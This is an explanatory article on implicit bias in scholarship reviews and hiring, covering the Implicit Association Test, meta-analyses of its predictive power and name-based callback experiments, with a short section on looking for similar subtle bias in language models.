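# Implicit bias in scholarship review, job interviews and other selection decisions, and the search for the same bias in language models

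## What is implicit bias, and why did researchers look for it in machine-written text?

Implicit bias is the influence of a person's social group on how others judge them, when those judging do not intend it and may not notice it. Psychologists and economists have studied it mainly in people who choose between candidates, such as managers, interviewers and scholarship panel members. More recently, computer scientists have begun to look for something similar in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can write about candidates and judge them.

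A reviewer is scoring two scholarship applications out of ten. The applicants have the same marks, both have run a student society, and both wrote good but slightly disorganised essays. The reviewer sincerely believes in equal treatment, but gives one applicant an 8 and the other, whose name and school suggest a different ethnic group from the reviewer's, a 7. The panel funds everyone who scores 7.5 or above. If a colleague asks why the scores differ, the reviewer says the second essay lacked focus.

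The difference between the 7 and the 8 does not by itself show bias. Reviewers can give the same file different scores on different days, and someone had to come second. Calling the 7 biased means claiming that the other file would have received the 8 if the names and schools had been swapped and nothing else had changed. Nobody can rerun a single decision that way, so researchers compare averages over many decisions.

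Explicit bias is a preference for or against a social group that a person knows they have and can report. Implicit bias can conflict with a person's stated beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) gives the example of Frank, who believes that women and men are equally suited to careers but may still hire men over equally qualified women. Affinity bias means favouring people or work that resemble oneself, and it can be either implicit or explicit. In *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, Rivera (2012) found that employers at elite professional firms wanted candidates who shared their leisure pursuits and style of self-presentation. The employers were well aware that they wanted this similarity, though they may not have thought of it as bias.

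### Bias in a mind, in an act and in a result

The word "bias" covers at least three things here, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

Early research treated bias as something in the mind. Greenwald and Banaji (1995), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, argued that past experience influences judgement in ways that people cannot discover by introspection. On this view, the reviewer holds an association, such as one between an ethnic group and academic promise, that a suitable test can detect. The best-known test is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task in which researchers infer associations from how fast people pair groups with words.

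Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick (2022), in *Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures*, instead define implicit bias as a property of behavior. They count a response as implicitly biased only if a cue about someone's social group changed it and the person responding was unaware of that effect. One reason for this definition is to avoid circular reasoning, in which researchers infer a hidden bias from a reviewer's scores and then use that bias to explain the same scores. But a biased IAT score fails the awareness condition, because most people who take the test soon notice that they are slower and make more mistakes when the pairings run against the stereotype. A looser definition, which requires only that the effect be unintended, avoids the question of how much people notice, which psychologists still dispute.

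Bias in a result means that groups end up with different selection rates, which can happen even when the selector treats every group the same way. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination*, describe an employer who applies a race-neutral rule about criminal records. If the police have discriminated, equally qualified applicants of different races will have different records, and the rule will lead to different selection rates. Similarly, a scholarship panel that rewards unpaid internships could disadvantage applicants who had to earn money in the summer.

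A biased act can also leave the result unchanged. Suppose the reviewer takes one point off every applicant from a certain group. An applicant who would have scored 9.5 gets 8.5 and still wins the scholarship, and one who would have scored 6 would have lost anyway. The penalty changes the outcome only for applicants who would have scored from 7.5 to just under 8.5, because it drops them below the cutoff of 7.5. A small bias can therefore change many awards if many applicants score near the cutoff, and a large bias may hardly affect selection rates if few do.

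### Why a fair-minded person might score two files differently

Economists have two standard explanations for unequal treatment. In taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker described in 1957, an employer dislikes dealing with a group and acts on the dislike. In statistical discrimination, a theory that goes back to Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow in the early 1970s, the employer need not dislike anyone. She cannot see directly how good an applicant is, so she fills the gap with what she believes about the applicant's group. In its simplest form the calculation is a weighted average:

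estimate = r × own score + (1 − r) × group average

Here r measures the score's reliability, from 0 to 1. Suppose two applicants both score 80 on a test with r = 0.6. If one belongs to a group that averages 70 and the other to a group that averages 60, their estimates are 76 and 72. The arithmetic alone produces this gap. A gap can also appear between groups with the same average if the employer thinks the test is less reliable for one of them.

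According to *Field Experiments on Discrimination*, a review of the experimental literature, economists would generally say that employers "should" discriminate statistically, because it raises profits and involves no animus. Some also call it fair, because it treats people with the same expected productivity alike. This doesn't help the applicant at 72, who may be just as good as the one at 76. The defence also assumes that the group averages are right.

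Employers' beliefs about groups may often be inaccurate. In an experiment reported in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019), participants playing employers saw profiles of 20 workers who had answered a set of questions, and named the highest wage they would pay each one. The profiles gave details such as country, gender and age, but not how well the worker had done. Employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the two groups had performed equally well. An economist who assumed that employers' beliefs were accurate would have attributed the gap to dislike of Americans. But when the researchers asked employers what they expected, they found that employers wrongly believed Americans had done much worse. After employers saw the true averages, their offers shifted toward correcting the mistake.

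The same researchers reviewed economics papers on discrimination from 1990 to 2018 and found that fewer than 7% considered inaccurate beliefs. *Misperception and informativeness in statistical discrimination* (2025) says most work in the field still assumes that perceptions are accurate. This limits what anyone can conclude from correspondence experiments, in which researchers send out matched applications that differ only in a signal of group, usually the name. These experiments can show that employers treat the groups differently, but they cannot show on their own whether the cause is dislike, a correct belief or a false one.

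It also cannot show whether the employers discriminated intentionally. Both standard economic models of discrimination describe people who discriminate consciously. In *Implicit Discrimination*, Bertrand, Chugh and Mullainathan (2005) proposed adding another kind that is unintentional and outside the person's awareness. Drawing on psychological research, they expected it where people are inattentive, short of time or facing an ambiguous choice. All three conditions may well apply to a reviewer near the bottom of a pile of good applications.

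In an early study, Bertrand and colleagues asked 115 people, mostly undergraduates, to pick the best 15 of 50 résumés. The researchers had randomly given each résumé a white-sounding or African-American-sounding first name. On average, the participants did not discriminate. Those who later said they had felt rushed picked fewer résumés with African-American names, and their choices were the most closely correlated with IAT scores. This fits the theory, but it depends on a subgroup defined by what participants reported after the task, and people who feel rushed may differ from the rest in other ways. The evidence is therefore weak, and the researchers called it preliminary.

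An older experiment suggests how a sincere person can make a biased judgement without hurrying. Darley and Gross (1983) asked students to judge the academic skills of a nine-year-old girl, Hannah. Students who knew only whether her family was rich or poor resisted using that information. Others also watched a 12-minute video in which Hannah got some test questions right and some wrong, which gave no clear picture of her ability. These students rated her skills at a higher grade level if they had been told her family was rich. The video seems to have given them something to base a judgement on, and her social class then shaped how they interpreted it. A scholarship reviewer could likewise interpret a slightly disorganised essay differently depending on the applicant's background.

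This evidence doesn't show whether the reviewer marked one applicant down or the other up. Greenwald and Pettigrew (2014), who also discuss the Hannah study, argue in *With Malice Toward None and Charity for Some* that in the contemporary United States, favouritism towards one's own group is plausibly a more important source of discrimination than hostility towards others. They imagine a manager with two equally good employees, Sylvia and Robert, both on the border between "meets expectations" and "exceeds expectations". The manager has nothing against Robert, but knows Sylvia a little because their daughters are at school together, and gives her the higher rating. Robert gets the lower rating, and with it a smaller raise and no promotion.

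Part of their evidence comes from experiments on helping. In a 1971 study in Brooklyn, callers pretended to be stranded drivers who had dialled a wrong number with their last coin, and asked the stranger who answered to ring a mechanic. White residents helped 65% of callers who sounded white and 53% of those who sounded Black. Residents could produce this gap without being rude, just by not doing the favour.

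A gap between two groups looks the same whether one gained or the other lost. To tell which happened, researchers need a measure in which a gain for one group is not automatically a loss for the other. Gaertner and Insko (2001) used such a measure in a laboratory study of arbitrary groups, and participants cared more about paying their own group well than about paying the other group badly. Greenwald and Pettigrew acknowledge that direct tests of their thesis are scarce. They note that hiring studies have not systematically reported the race of the people making the decisions, so nobody can tell whether those people were favouring their own group. In two studies of tipping, Black customers as well as white ones tipped white taxi drivers and waiters more than Black ones, so people can favour a higher-status group as well as their own.

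An auditor who searched the files in the Sylvia case for signs of bias would find no hostility. Robert's rating is defensible, and no one wrote an unkind word about him.

### From reviewers to language models

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can continue or answer text. In the first stage of training, the program receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to make the word that actually came next more probable. It repeats this across a large share of the public internet and many books. If the text pairs "nurse" with "she" more often than with "he", the model's predictions will tend to do so too, even though nobody wrote a rule about nurses. In a later stage, called post-training,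 developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, and they reward it for, among other things, avoiding openly prejudiced ones. This changes how the model answers questions, but it could either remove the associations from the first stage or mostly hide them.

The link to scholarship panels and job interviews comes from Kumar, Yunusov and Emami (2024), in *Subtle Biases Need Subtler Measures*. They had models write and judge short creative pieces such as stories and poems, and devised one score for representative bias and another for affinity bias. Representative bias means treating one group's experience as the normal case, so that unprompted text resembles that group's. Affinity bias in a person means favouring what resembles oneself. A model has no ethnicity or home town for an applicant to share, so Kumar and colleagues use the term for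 a model's tendency to favour text linked to certain groups.

To explain why subtle bias deserves attention, they point to research on its "potential effects" in scholarship reviews and job interviews, and cite Dovidio and colleagues (2016) and Purkiss and colleagues (2006). That takes them one sentence. Spelled out with the help of the rest of their paper, the argument needs three premises:

1. Subtle bias changes whom people select. Without this, the studies of reviewers and interviewers give no reason to worry about models.
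2. Models learn from human text and now do similar work. Kumar and colleagues mention hiring, essay grading and even judicial decisions, and ask whether models perpetuate human biases there.
3. Tests for open prejudice miss subtle bias. Earlier research, in their account, looked mainly for overt bias, with tools such as toxicity analysis and hate-speech detection. A model could pass such tests and still prefer one group's work every time, much as the manager preferred Sylvia.

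The premises can fail independently. Even if subtle bias had little effect on human selection, bias in a model might still matter, because one model can score every file in a competition with the same bias, while panel members may be biased in different directions. The argument would then have to rest on evidence about models. Training on human text is a reason to expect some bias, but it doesn't determine the size or direction, since post-training may weaken an association or overcorrect for it. The following sections examine each premise, starting with whether implicit bias in people can be measured well enough to predict their decisions.

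## How is implicit bias measured, and does it predict decisions?

Asking reviewers whether they prefer one ethnic group to another can reveal explicit bias if they answer honestly, but not associations they would deny or have never thought about. In 1998 the psychologists Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which is meant to detect such associations by having people sort items quickly instead of answering questions about their attitudes.

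### Inside the test

A typical race IAT has seven blocks. Names and words appear one at a time in the middle of a screen, and the person presses a left or right key for each.

1. Names only: left for names common among Black Americans, right for names common among white Americans.
2. Words only: left for pleasant words, right for unpleasant ones such as "suffering".
3. Names and words mixed: left for a Black name or a pleasant word, right for a white name or an unpleasant word.
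4. The same as block 3, but longer.
5. Names only, with the keys swapped: left for white names, right for Black names.
6. Names and words mixed: left for a white name or a pleasant word, right for a Black name or an unpleasant word.
7. The same as block 6, but longer.

The idea is that people sort faster when the two categories sharing a key already go together in their minds. Suppose the scholarship reviewer takes 850 milliseconds on average when Black names share a key with pleasant words, and 700 when white names do. Over all these trials, the reviewer's times have a standard deviation of 300 milliseconds. The score, known as D, is the difference between the two averages divided by that standard deviation:

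D = (850 − 700) / 300 = 0.5

Dividing by the standard deviation matters because a gap of 150 milliseconds means less in someone whose times vary a lot. With a standard deviation of 600 milliseconds, the same gap would give a D of only 0.25. In *An exploration of possible unconscious ethnic biases in higher education*, Beattie, Cohen and McGuire (2013) call a score between 0.5 and 0.8 a moderate preference and 0.8 or more a strong one. These cut-offs come from statistical conventions about effect size, not from evidence about the score at which people start to treat candidates differently.

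A D of 0.5 also measures only the difference between the reviewer's associations with two groups. The reviewer might have warm associations with white people and neutral ones with Black people, or neutral associations with white people and cold ones with Black people, and the score would be the same. A slow answer can also have causes other than an association. Some psychologists attribute part of the delay to the effort of switching between sorting by group and sorting by meaning. Others think people simplify the task by looking for the categories that stand out most, which is easier when those categories share a key.

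Large groups nevertheless produce a consistent pattern. Beattie and colleagues cite results from about 103,000 white visitors to the website Project Implicit between 1998 and 2000. Their average preference for white people was 0.83 standard deviations on the IAT, compared with 0.59 when the site asked them directly. Black visitors reported a strong preference for Black people, but their IAT scores showed a slight preference for white people.

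Individual scores are much less stable. *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, 2015) reports that the correlation between two sittings of the test is typically .5 to .6. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept the same relative positions, and 0 would mean that the first score did not help predict the second. At .55, if scores follow a normal distribution, nearly a third of the people in the top half at the first sitting would fall into the bottom half at the second. All three psychologists helped develop the IAT, and they warn that using it to identify people likely to discriminate would produce too many errors. They consider it better suited to studying large groups, where the errors tend to average out.

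### Do people with higher scores discriminate more?

To test whether implicit bias predicts decisions, researchers give people the IAT, observe how they judge or treat members of different groups, and calculate the correlation. Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many such studies, have shaped the debate. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald and three colleagues, 2009) combined 122 reports on subjects ranging from race to consumer choices. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) covered only race and ethnicity. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018) covered bias towards social groups of all kinds and had the most data on such bias, from 217 reports and 36,071 people.

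| Meta-analysis | Behaviour to predict | IAT | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* | All subjects | .27 | .36 |
| Same review | Behaviour between Black and white people | .24 | .12 |
| Oswald and colleagues | Race and ethnicity | .14 | .12 |
| Kurdi and colleagues | All social groups | .14 | .11 |

The last row shows what each measure adds when researchers use both, so it is not strictly comparable with the plain correlations above it. Still, all the figures for discrimination are low. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of .14 means that about 54% of the people in the top half of IAT scores would also be in the top half for discriminatory behaviour, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. With a correlation of .24, the figure would be about 58%.

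The first two meta-analyses differ mainly in which results they include. The 2009 review included a correlation only if theory or the study's researchers gave a reason to expect one. Oswald and colleagues included any correlation with something that arguably measured discrimination. For instance, one study had people judge whether a Black person was better at athletics or academic work. The 2009 review included the correlation between this judgement and an IAT about that stereotype, but left out the correlation with a general IAT about liking Black and white people. Oswald and colleagues included both correlations.

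Greenwald and colleagues later compared the two data sets. The 100 correlations that appeared identically in both averaged .26, while 52 that only the broader rule admitted averaged .03. When they applied the narrower 2009 rule to the data from Oswald and colleagues, the figure for race rose to .20, close to the original .24. They called both rules justifiable, but each has a drawback. The broader rule lowers the average by including some correlations that nobody had reason to expect. The narrower rule relies partly on what researchers said they expected, and they may find it easier to justify an expectation once they have the result.

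The lower average includes 33 correlations between race IAT scores and how people judged or treated a white person, which averaged about zero. Greenwald and colleagues admit they have no strong theoretical reason to expect this, since the score depends as much on associations with white people as on those with Black people. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Greenwald and Pettigrew's argument that discrimination comes more from favouritism than from hostility. If race IAT scores mainly reflected favouritism, people with high scores should treat white people especially well.

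Kurdi and colleagues found that the correlation between IAT scores and behaviour varied greatly with study design. It averaged .37 where researchers set out to test this link, used the standard IAT with clearly opposed words, compared the treatment of two groups, and matched the test closely to the behaviour. It averaged .02 where studies did badly on all these points. The .37 average comes from only 13 results, and most studies in the meta-analysis were far too small to detect the effects researchers were looking for.

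Even a reliable correlation between IAT scores and decisions would not show whether anyone had discriminated. Suppose people with low IAT scores accept 60% of Black candidates and 50% of equally qualified white candidates, while people with high scores accept 50% of both. Higher scores go with worse treatment of Black candidates relative to white ones, so the correlation is positive, yet nobody has disadvantaged a Black candidate. *Anti-Black Bias on the IAT predicts Pro-Black Bias in Behavior* (2019), a post on the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog Replication Index, describes a similar pattern in experiments where participants accepted or rejected candidates for an honour society. As a group, the participants favoured Black candidates, although their IAT scores indicated a bias against Black people.

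*A closer look at the discrimination outcomes in the IAT literature* (Carlsson and Agerström, 2016) reports that many of the outcomes in the 2013 meta-analysis, such as brain activity, were not discrimination, and that the rest showed hardly any discrimination on average. The low correlations are therefore less damaging to the IAT than they first appear, because a test cannot predict behaviour that barely occurs. But this also means that these studies provide little evidence that the test works.

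If the associations do cause discrimination, changing them should change behaviour. Patrick Forscher and colleagues (2019) pooled 492 studies of procedures meant to change scores on implicit measures, including the IAT. Some procedures changed the scores, usually by a small amount, but these changes did not explain any change in behaviour. The scores may reflect something that has little influence on what people do, or the changes may have been too small, and the measures of behaviour too crude, for an effect to show. Either way, a lower IAT score after bias training is poor evidence that someone will choose candidates more fairly.

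### Studies of people choosing candidates

Most of this research took place in laboratories, and much of it had little to do with selection decisions. A few studies examine situations closer to scholarship review.

*Automatic associations and discrimination in hiring* (Rooth, 2010) tested the IAT against real hiring decisions. It combined two correspondence experiments, using Swedish and Arab-Muslim men's names, with IATs taken by recruiters at the Swedish employers. Recruiters whose associations with Arab-Muslim men were one standard deviation more negative were five percentage points less likely to invite such an applicant to interview. An earlier Swedish experiment, *Evidence of ethnic discrimination in the Swedish labor market using experimental data* (Carlsson and Rooth, 2007), found that applications with Swedish names received 50% more callbacks than identical ones with Middle Eastern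 names, a gap of about ten percentage points. A difference of two standard deviations between recruiters would therefore change an Arab-Muslim applicant's chance of an interview by about as much as the applicant's name did on average in the earlier experiment.

According to Beattie and colleagues, recruiters' stated attitudes did not predict whom they invited, which makes the IAT result more interesting. But because the experiments were covert, recruiters could take the test only afterwards, and the analysis could include only those who agreed to take it. Recruiters with more negative associations may also have worked for different kinds of firms or with different customers. Rooth's result is good evidence that the scores and the decisions were correlated, but weaker evidence that the associations caused the decisions.

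Beattie and colleagues used simulated hiring decisions, which gave them more control than real ones would have. They recruited 96 people at a leading British university, mostly students, half of them white and half from ethnic minorities. Each participant read four CVs for a lectureship in health psychology and four for an administrative post. A pretest without names or photographs had shown that the CVs for each post were about equally good. The researchers randomly assigned white or minority names and photographs to the CVs, so that every participant saw two white and two minority candidates per post. Participants rated each candidate out of seven, then had one minute to choose two for interview. Afterwards they took an IAT with white and non-white faces.

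The 48 white participants gave 77% of their interview places for the lectureship to white candidates. Of these participants, 29 chose two white candidates, 16 chose one white and one minority candidate, and 3 chose two minority candidates. Their average D scores were 1.17, 0.71 and −0.22 respectively. When asked directly, participants reported no racial preference on average, and their answers did not predict their choices as well as the IAT did.

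The 29 participants who chose two white candidates had not rated them higher. Their median rating was 5 for both white and minority candidates. Beattie and colleagues suggest that careful rating limited bias, which then affected the choices because participants had only one minute to make them. This fits the proposal by Bertrand and colleagues that people discriminate unintentionally when they feel rushed. But nobody in the experiment chose without a time limit, so the limit may not have caused the preference. Participants who had rated everyone about the same may instead have used ethnicity as a tiebreaker.

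Minority participants favoured their own side too, giving 62% of the lectureship places to minority candidates. Thirteen of them chose two minority candidates, whom they had also rated higher (a median of 6 against 4.5). Beattie and colleagues say these participants chose the candidates they thought best. But the CVs were equally good, so rating minority candidates higher is as much a sign of bias as an unexplained choice of white ones. IAT scores did not predict the minority participants' choices for the lectureship.

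For the administrative post, most participants of either background chose one white and one minority candidate. Bias in favour of white lecturers might reflect a stereotype about academic work, but the IAT in this study measured general preference. The smallest groups, such as the three people behind the average of −0.22, are also too small to support strong conclusions.

Leanne Son Hing and colleagues (2008) found a similar pattern in a Canadian experiment, which Beattie and colleagues describe. White judges recommended Asian candidates who were clearly better qualified than their white rivals, but preferred the white candidate when qualifications were similar. Judges with a stronger bias against Asians on the IAT were more likely to show that preference.

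Committees may behave differently from individuals, since members can correct one another. Isabelle Régner and colleagues (2019) studied 40 French national committees that award elite research posts, in fields from particle physics to the social sciences. Committee members took an IAT that measured whether they associated science with men, and said whether they believed external barriers such as discrimination held women back. The researchers examined the committees' real decisions over two years, announcing the study in the first year and not reminding the committees of it in the second.

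In the second year, committees with stronger associations between science and men promoted fewer women than they had in the first, but only if they tended not to believe that women faced external barriers. Among committees that did believe this, IAT scores did not predict choosing more men. This may be because people who take bias seriously watch for it in their own judgement. But belief was not assigned at random, so the committees that believed in these barriers may also have differed in other ways, such as their field or the women who applied. The result also depends on a combination of association, belief and year among only 40 committees, so it especially needs to be repeated with new data.

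### Could a small effect matter?

Greenwald and colleagues argue that even correlations as low as those Oswald and colleagues found can have large consequences for society. They note that US courts can find adverse impact, a gap large enough to call for justification, when one group succeeds less than four-fifths as often as another. Suppose two groups of equal size apply for scholarships and half of all applicants succeed. If the groups' success rates were 55.6% and 44.4%, the second group would be exactly at the four-fifths threshold, but the correlation between group and success would be only .11. If just a tenth of all applicants succeeded, a correlation of .04 would be enough to put the second group at that threshold.

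They illustrate this with Rooth's experiments, in which Arab-Muslim applicants had 67% and 59% of the success rate of Swedish ones, even though the correlations between the applicant's name and the employer's response were just .11 and .18. A small correlation can therefore describe serious discrimination, but these correlations don't measure how much of that discrimination is related to recruiters' IAT scores.

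The second part of their argument is that small effects add up when they are repeated. Suppose a career has 25 hurdles, and members of one group have a 99% chance of clearing each one while members of another have a 98% chance. The chance of clearing all of them is .99²⁵, or 78%, for the first group and .98²⁵, or 60%, for the second. A one-point difference at each hurdle grows to about 17 points. Small effects can also add up across many people. Using the correlation from Oswald and colleagues and records of police stops in New York, Greenwald and colleagues estimated that the gap between stops of Black and white people would shrink by nearly 10,000 a year if every officer scored one standard deviation below the IAT average instead of one above.

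*Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, by the same team as the 2013 meta-analysis, replied that these exercises rest on "untested and arguably untenable assumptions". The police example applies a correlation found mostly in laboratories to officers on the street. It also assumes that changing officers' scores would change their stops, which Forscher and colleagues could not confirm. Replication Index likewise objects that a measure can correlate with behaviour without causing it, and puts the average correlation in the most recent data at only .097.

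Fuller (2021) quotes the philosopher Edouard Machery's description of the IAT's predictive validity as "extremely low", but defends the view that implicit racial biases have significant discriminatory effects in at least some circumstances. The effects of any bias, implicit or explicit, add up over repeated decisions if it pushes in the same direction each time. The evidence so far does not settle how much of that bias IAT scores capture.

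### Are people unaware of it?

Critics also question whether the IAT measures anything that people are unaware of. Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their own scores for several social groups before taking the tests, and the predictions were highly accurate. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people cannot detect these associations in themselves. It suggests that many people who report no preference either do not regard a passing feeling as their real attitude or would rather not mention it. Participants in the Beattie study could easily report no preference for either reason, because the explicit question used a five-point scale from a strong preference for non-white people to a strong preference for white people.

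In *Anomalies in Implicit Attitudes Research* (2022), Machery argues that after more than two decades of research, psychologists still cannot say with confidence what indirect measures such as the IAT capture. He adds that people's scores are unstable and that there is little evidence that whatever lies behind them causes behaviour. He therefore doubts that the concept of implicit bias is sound. Gawronski and colleagues keep the concept but define it by unnoticed effects on judgement rather than by test scores.

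Hahn's evidence affects these two positions differently. Someone may know that they associate a group with academic promise and still not notice when that association lowers a score from 8 to 7. To find out whether people notice, researchers would have to compare their decisions on files that differed only in group, then ask them whether group had played any part. The studies of Swedish recruiters, British students and French committees compared IAT scores with choices, so they don't show how many of those people were aware of any effect on their decisions.

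## How much does a name change the fate of a job application?

Correspondence experiments record how recruiters respond to matched applications under different names, rather than what the recruiters think. In the best-known example, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago.

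### Building the applicants

They started with résumés that real job seekers had posted online, removed the names and contact details, and sorted the résumés into a stronger and a weaker group. They then improved the stronger ones by adding a few features such as volunteer work or extra computer skills. To protect the job seekers, they used Boston résumés in Chicago and vice versa, and replaced the schools and employers with local ones.

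Next they needed names that employers would associate with one race. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to pick first names that were much more common among Black babies than white babies, or the reverse. They then asked people in public places in Chicago which race they associated with each name, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which many people did not recognise as distinctively Black.

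For most advertisements, the researchers chose two stronger and two weaker résumés that suited the job. They randomly gave one stronger and one weaker résumé Black names and the other two white names. Employers could reply by voicemail or email, and the researchers counted every invitation to interview.

Assigning the names at random isolates their effect. A résumé layout that puts employers off, for example, will appear under white names about as often as under Black names, so it will lower both groups' callback rates about equally. The same is true of every other feature, including those nobody measured. The two sets of résumés did turn out almost identical, with an average of 7.86 years of experience under white names and 7.83 under Black names.

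### Two ways to describe a gap

Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. Each group had 2,435 applicants, and the white names received 1.5 times as many callbacks. An applicant with a white name had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and an applicant with a Black name about 15. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a white name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience would.

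In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters used the same method on a much larger scale. They sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies, usually eight per job, half with Black names and half with white ones. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the white applicants and 23.0% of the Black ones.

A third experiment, *Do black lives matter to employers?*, covered applicants in Boston and Philadelphia who had worked in policing, firefighting or code enforcement. The figures below are for the period before the killing of George Floyd in 2020.

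| Experiment | White names | Black names | Callback gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.2 pp | 1.50 |
| *Do black lives matter to employers?* | 24.5% | 17.9% | 6.6 pp | 1.37 |
| Kline and colleagues | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 pp | 1.09 |

The first experiment has the highest ratio of white to Black callbacks, but the second has a gap twice as large in percentage points. White applicants got 50% more callbacks than Black applicants in the first experiment and 9% more in the third, but the gaps in percentage points are much closer. For every 1,000 applications, Black applicants got 32 fewer callbacks in the first and 21 fewer in the third. The ratios differ so much mainly because employers in the first experiment rarely called anyone, so a gap of a few points was large relative to the callback rate. The two experiments look almost the same if we count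 failures instead of callbacks, since Black applicants were about 3.5% more likely than white applicants to hear nothing in the first and 2.8% more likely in the third.

The ratio measures how much harder someone has to search, which matters most when suitable vacancies are scarce. The gap in percentage points, which Kline and colleagues prefer, measures how many opportunities a group loses. Both measures are valid, but quoting only "50% more callbacks" or only "two percentage points" misleads readers about how much discrimination the experiments found.

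### Which employers discriminate?

An average gap in callbacks doesn't show whether most employers discriminate a little or a few discriminate a lot. The responses to a single advertisement can't show this either. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, 83% of employers called nobody, 8.4% favoured the white applicants and 3.5% favoured the Black ones. Some of that last group may have preferred Black applicants, but an employer who calls only one of four similar applicants is counted as favouring that applicant's race even if the choice was random.

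Kline and colleagues dealt with this problem by applying repeatedly to the same companies, for up to 125 jobs at each, all in different counties. Even then, luck makes the measured gaps differ more than the true ones. They estimated how much luck contributes and subtracted it:

variance of true gaps = variance of measured gaps − average squared sampling error

The remaining standard deviation of the gap across companies was 1.9 percentage points, almost as large as the average gap. The differences also lasted. The researchers predicted each company's gap from the first three rounds of applications, and these predictions correlated at about .7 with the underlying gaps in the last two rounds.

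The 20% of companies with the largest gaps accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the 20% with the smallest gaps accounted for less than 5%. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a rule that allows about one in 20 of its accusations to be false. The other companies may also have discriminated, since the data are consistent with nearly all the companies favouring white applicants at least slightly and a few doing so heavily. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), by the same researchers, develops a method for grading employers from such noisy measurements.

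Industry explained about half of the variation between companies. The average gap was about 4 percentage points among car dealers and related services, but only about 1 point among banks. Location explained very little. Gaps were smaller at companies whose replies tended to come from the same phone numbers, a sign of centralised hiring. Perhaps these companies relied more on rules and less on individual managers' discretion, but this is a correlation, and they may differ in other ways. Researchers still know little about why some organisations discriminate more than others, according to *Hiring Discrimination in the Organisational Context* (2026), which presents a new survey of 2,506 European recruiters.

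### Change over time

*Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows No Change in Racial Discrimination in Hiring* (Quillian, Pager and colleagues, 2017) combined 24 US studies conducted since 1989. White applicants received on average 36% more callbacks than Black applicants and 24% more than Latino applicants. The difference between white and Black applicants did not change over 25 years, but there was modest evidence that discrimination against Latinos declined.

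*Trends in Hiring Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities* (Quillian and Lee, 2022) later reviewed 90 studies, covering 174,079 applications in six Western countries. It measured discrimination as the number of applications a minority applicant must send, for each one a white applicant sends, to get the same number of callbacks. On average, that number barely changed, rising by 0.0001 a year. But discrimination fell in France, although it remained high, and rose in the Netherlands. Applicants with Middle Eastern or North African origins faced more discrimination in the 2000s than in the 1990s.

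Louis Lippens and colleagues, by contrast, found that ethnic discrimination in Europe declined between 2005 and 2020. Quillian and Lee point out that this analysis did not separate countries or minority groups, or adjust for differences between studies. Researchers tested different jobs and groups in different years, so the apparent decline may partly reflect changes in what they studied. The two reviews also cover different periods, and a recent decline in some countries would be compatible with no overall change over several decades.

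The ratio of 1.09 at large US companies is well below the earlier 1.36, but this does not necessarily mean that employers in general have become fairer. The same gap in percentage points produces a larger ratio when callback rates are low. Kline and colleagues compare their result with two other recent US experiments, which found gaps of 2.6 and 2.4 pp. All three gaps are similar in percentage points, but the ratios are 1.09, 1.17 and 1.23. Very large companies may also discriminate less than small ones.

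### Gender and other grounds

The size of the effect depends on which group the name signals, even within one experiment. In Britain, *London Calls?* found that white British applicants received 1.18 times as many callbacks as applicants from elsewhere in Europe, but 1.91 times as many as non-white minorities.

Employers at the 108 US companies contacted men and women equally often on average, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out an average gap larger than about 0.6 pp. But this average combined discrimination against men at some companies with discrimination against women at others. The gaps at individual companies had a standard deviation of 2.7 pp, more than for race. Clothing shops favoured women by about 6 pp, while wholesalers of durable goods favoured men by about 3 pp. Employers tended to favour women for jobs that involved dealing with customers and men for jobs that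 required manual skills.

Gender also interacted with race. The penalty for a Black name was 1.4 pp larger for women than for men.

*The state of hiring discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2023) compared many grounds of discrimination using correspondence experiments from around the world. It found that discrimination against disabled, older and less physically attractive applicants was about as severe as discrimination against ethnic minorities. The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams notes in *Who Gets the Callback?* that the results show less discrimination by religion, class and marital status, and a slight overall preference for women. That preference could depend on which jobs researchers tested, because gender gaps vary so much between kinds of work.

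### Does the name signal only race?

Random assignment shows that the name caused the gap, but a name can suggest more than race. An employer who reads "Latoya" may picture someone from a poor family and react to that. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, about 61% of Black girls with the names used in the experiment had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 92% of the white girls.

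Within each racial group, names linked to better-educated mothers did not do better, although they should have if class explained the gap. Among the Black women's names, Aisha had the best-educated mothers and the lowest callback rate, 2.2%, while Ebony had the highest rate, 9.6%. In all four combinations of race and gender, callback rates fell slightly as mothers' education rose, though none of these correlations was statistically significant. This is a weak test, because each group had only about nine names. The larger experiment used 19 first names for each combination of race and gender, and there too the differences between names within a group were no greater than chance could explain.

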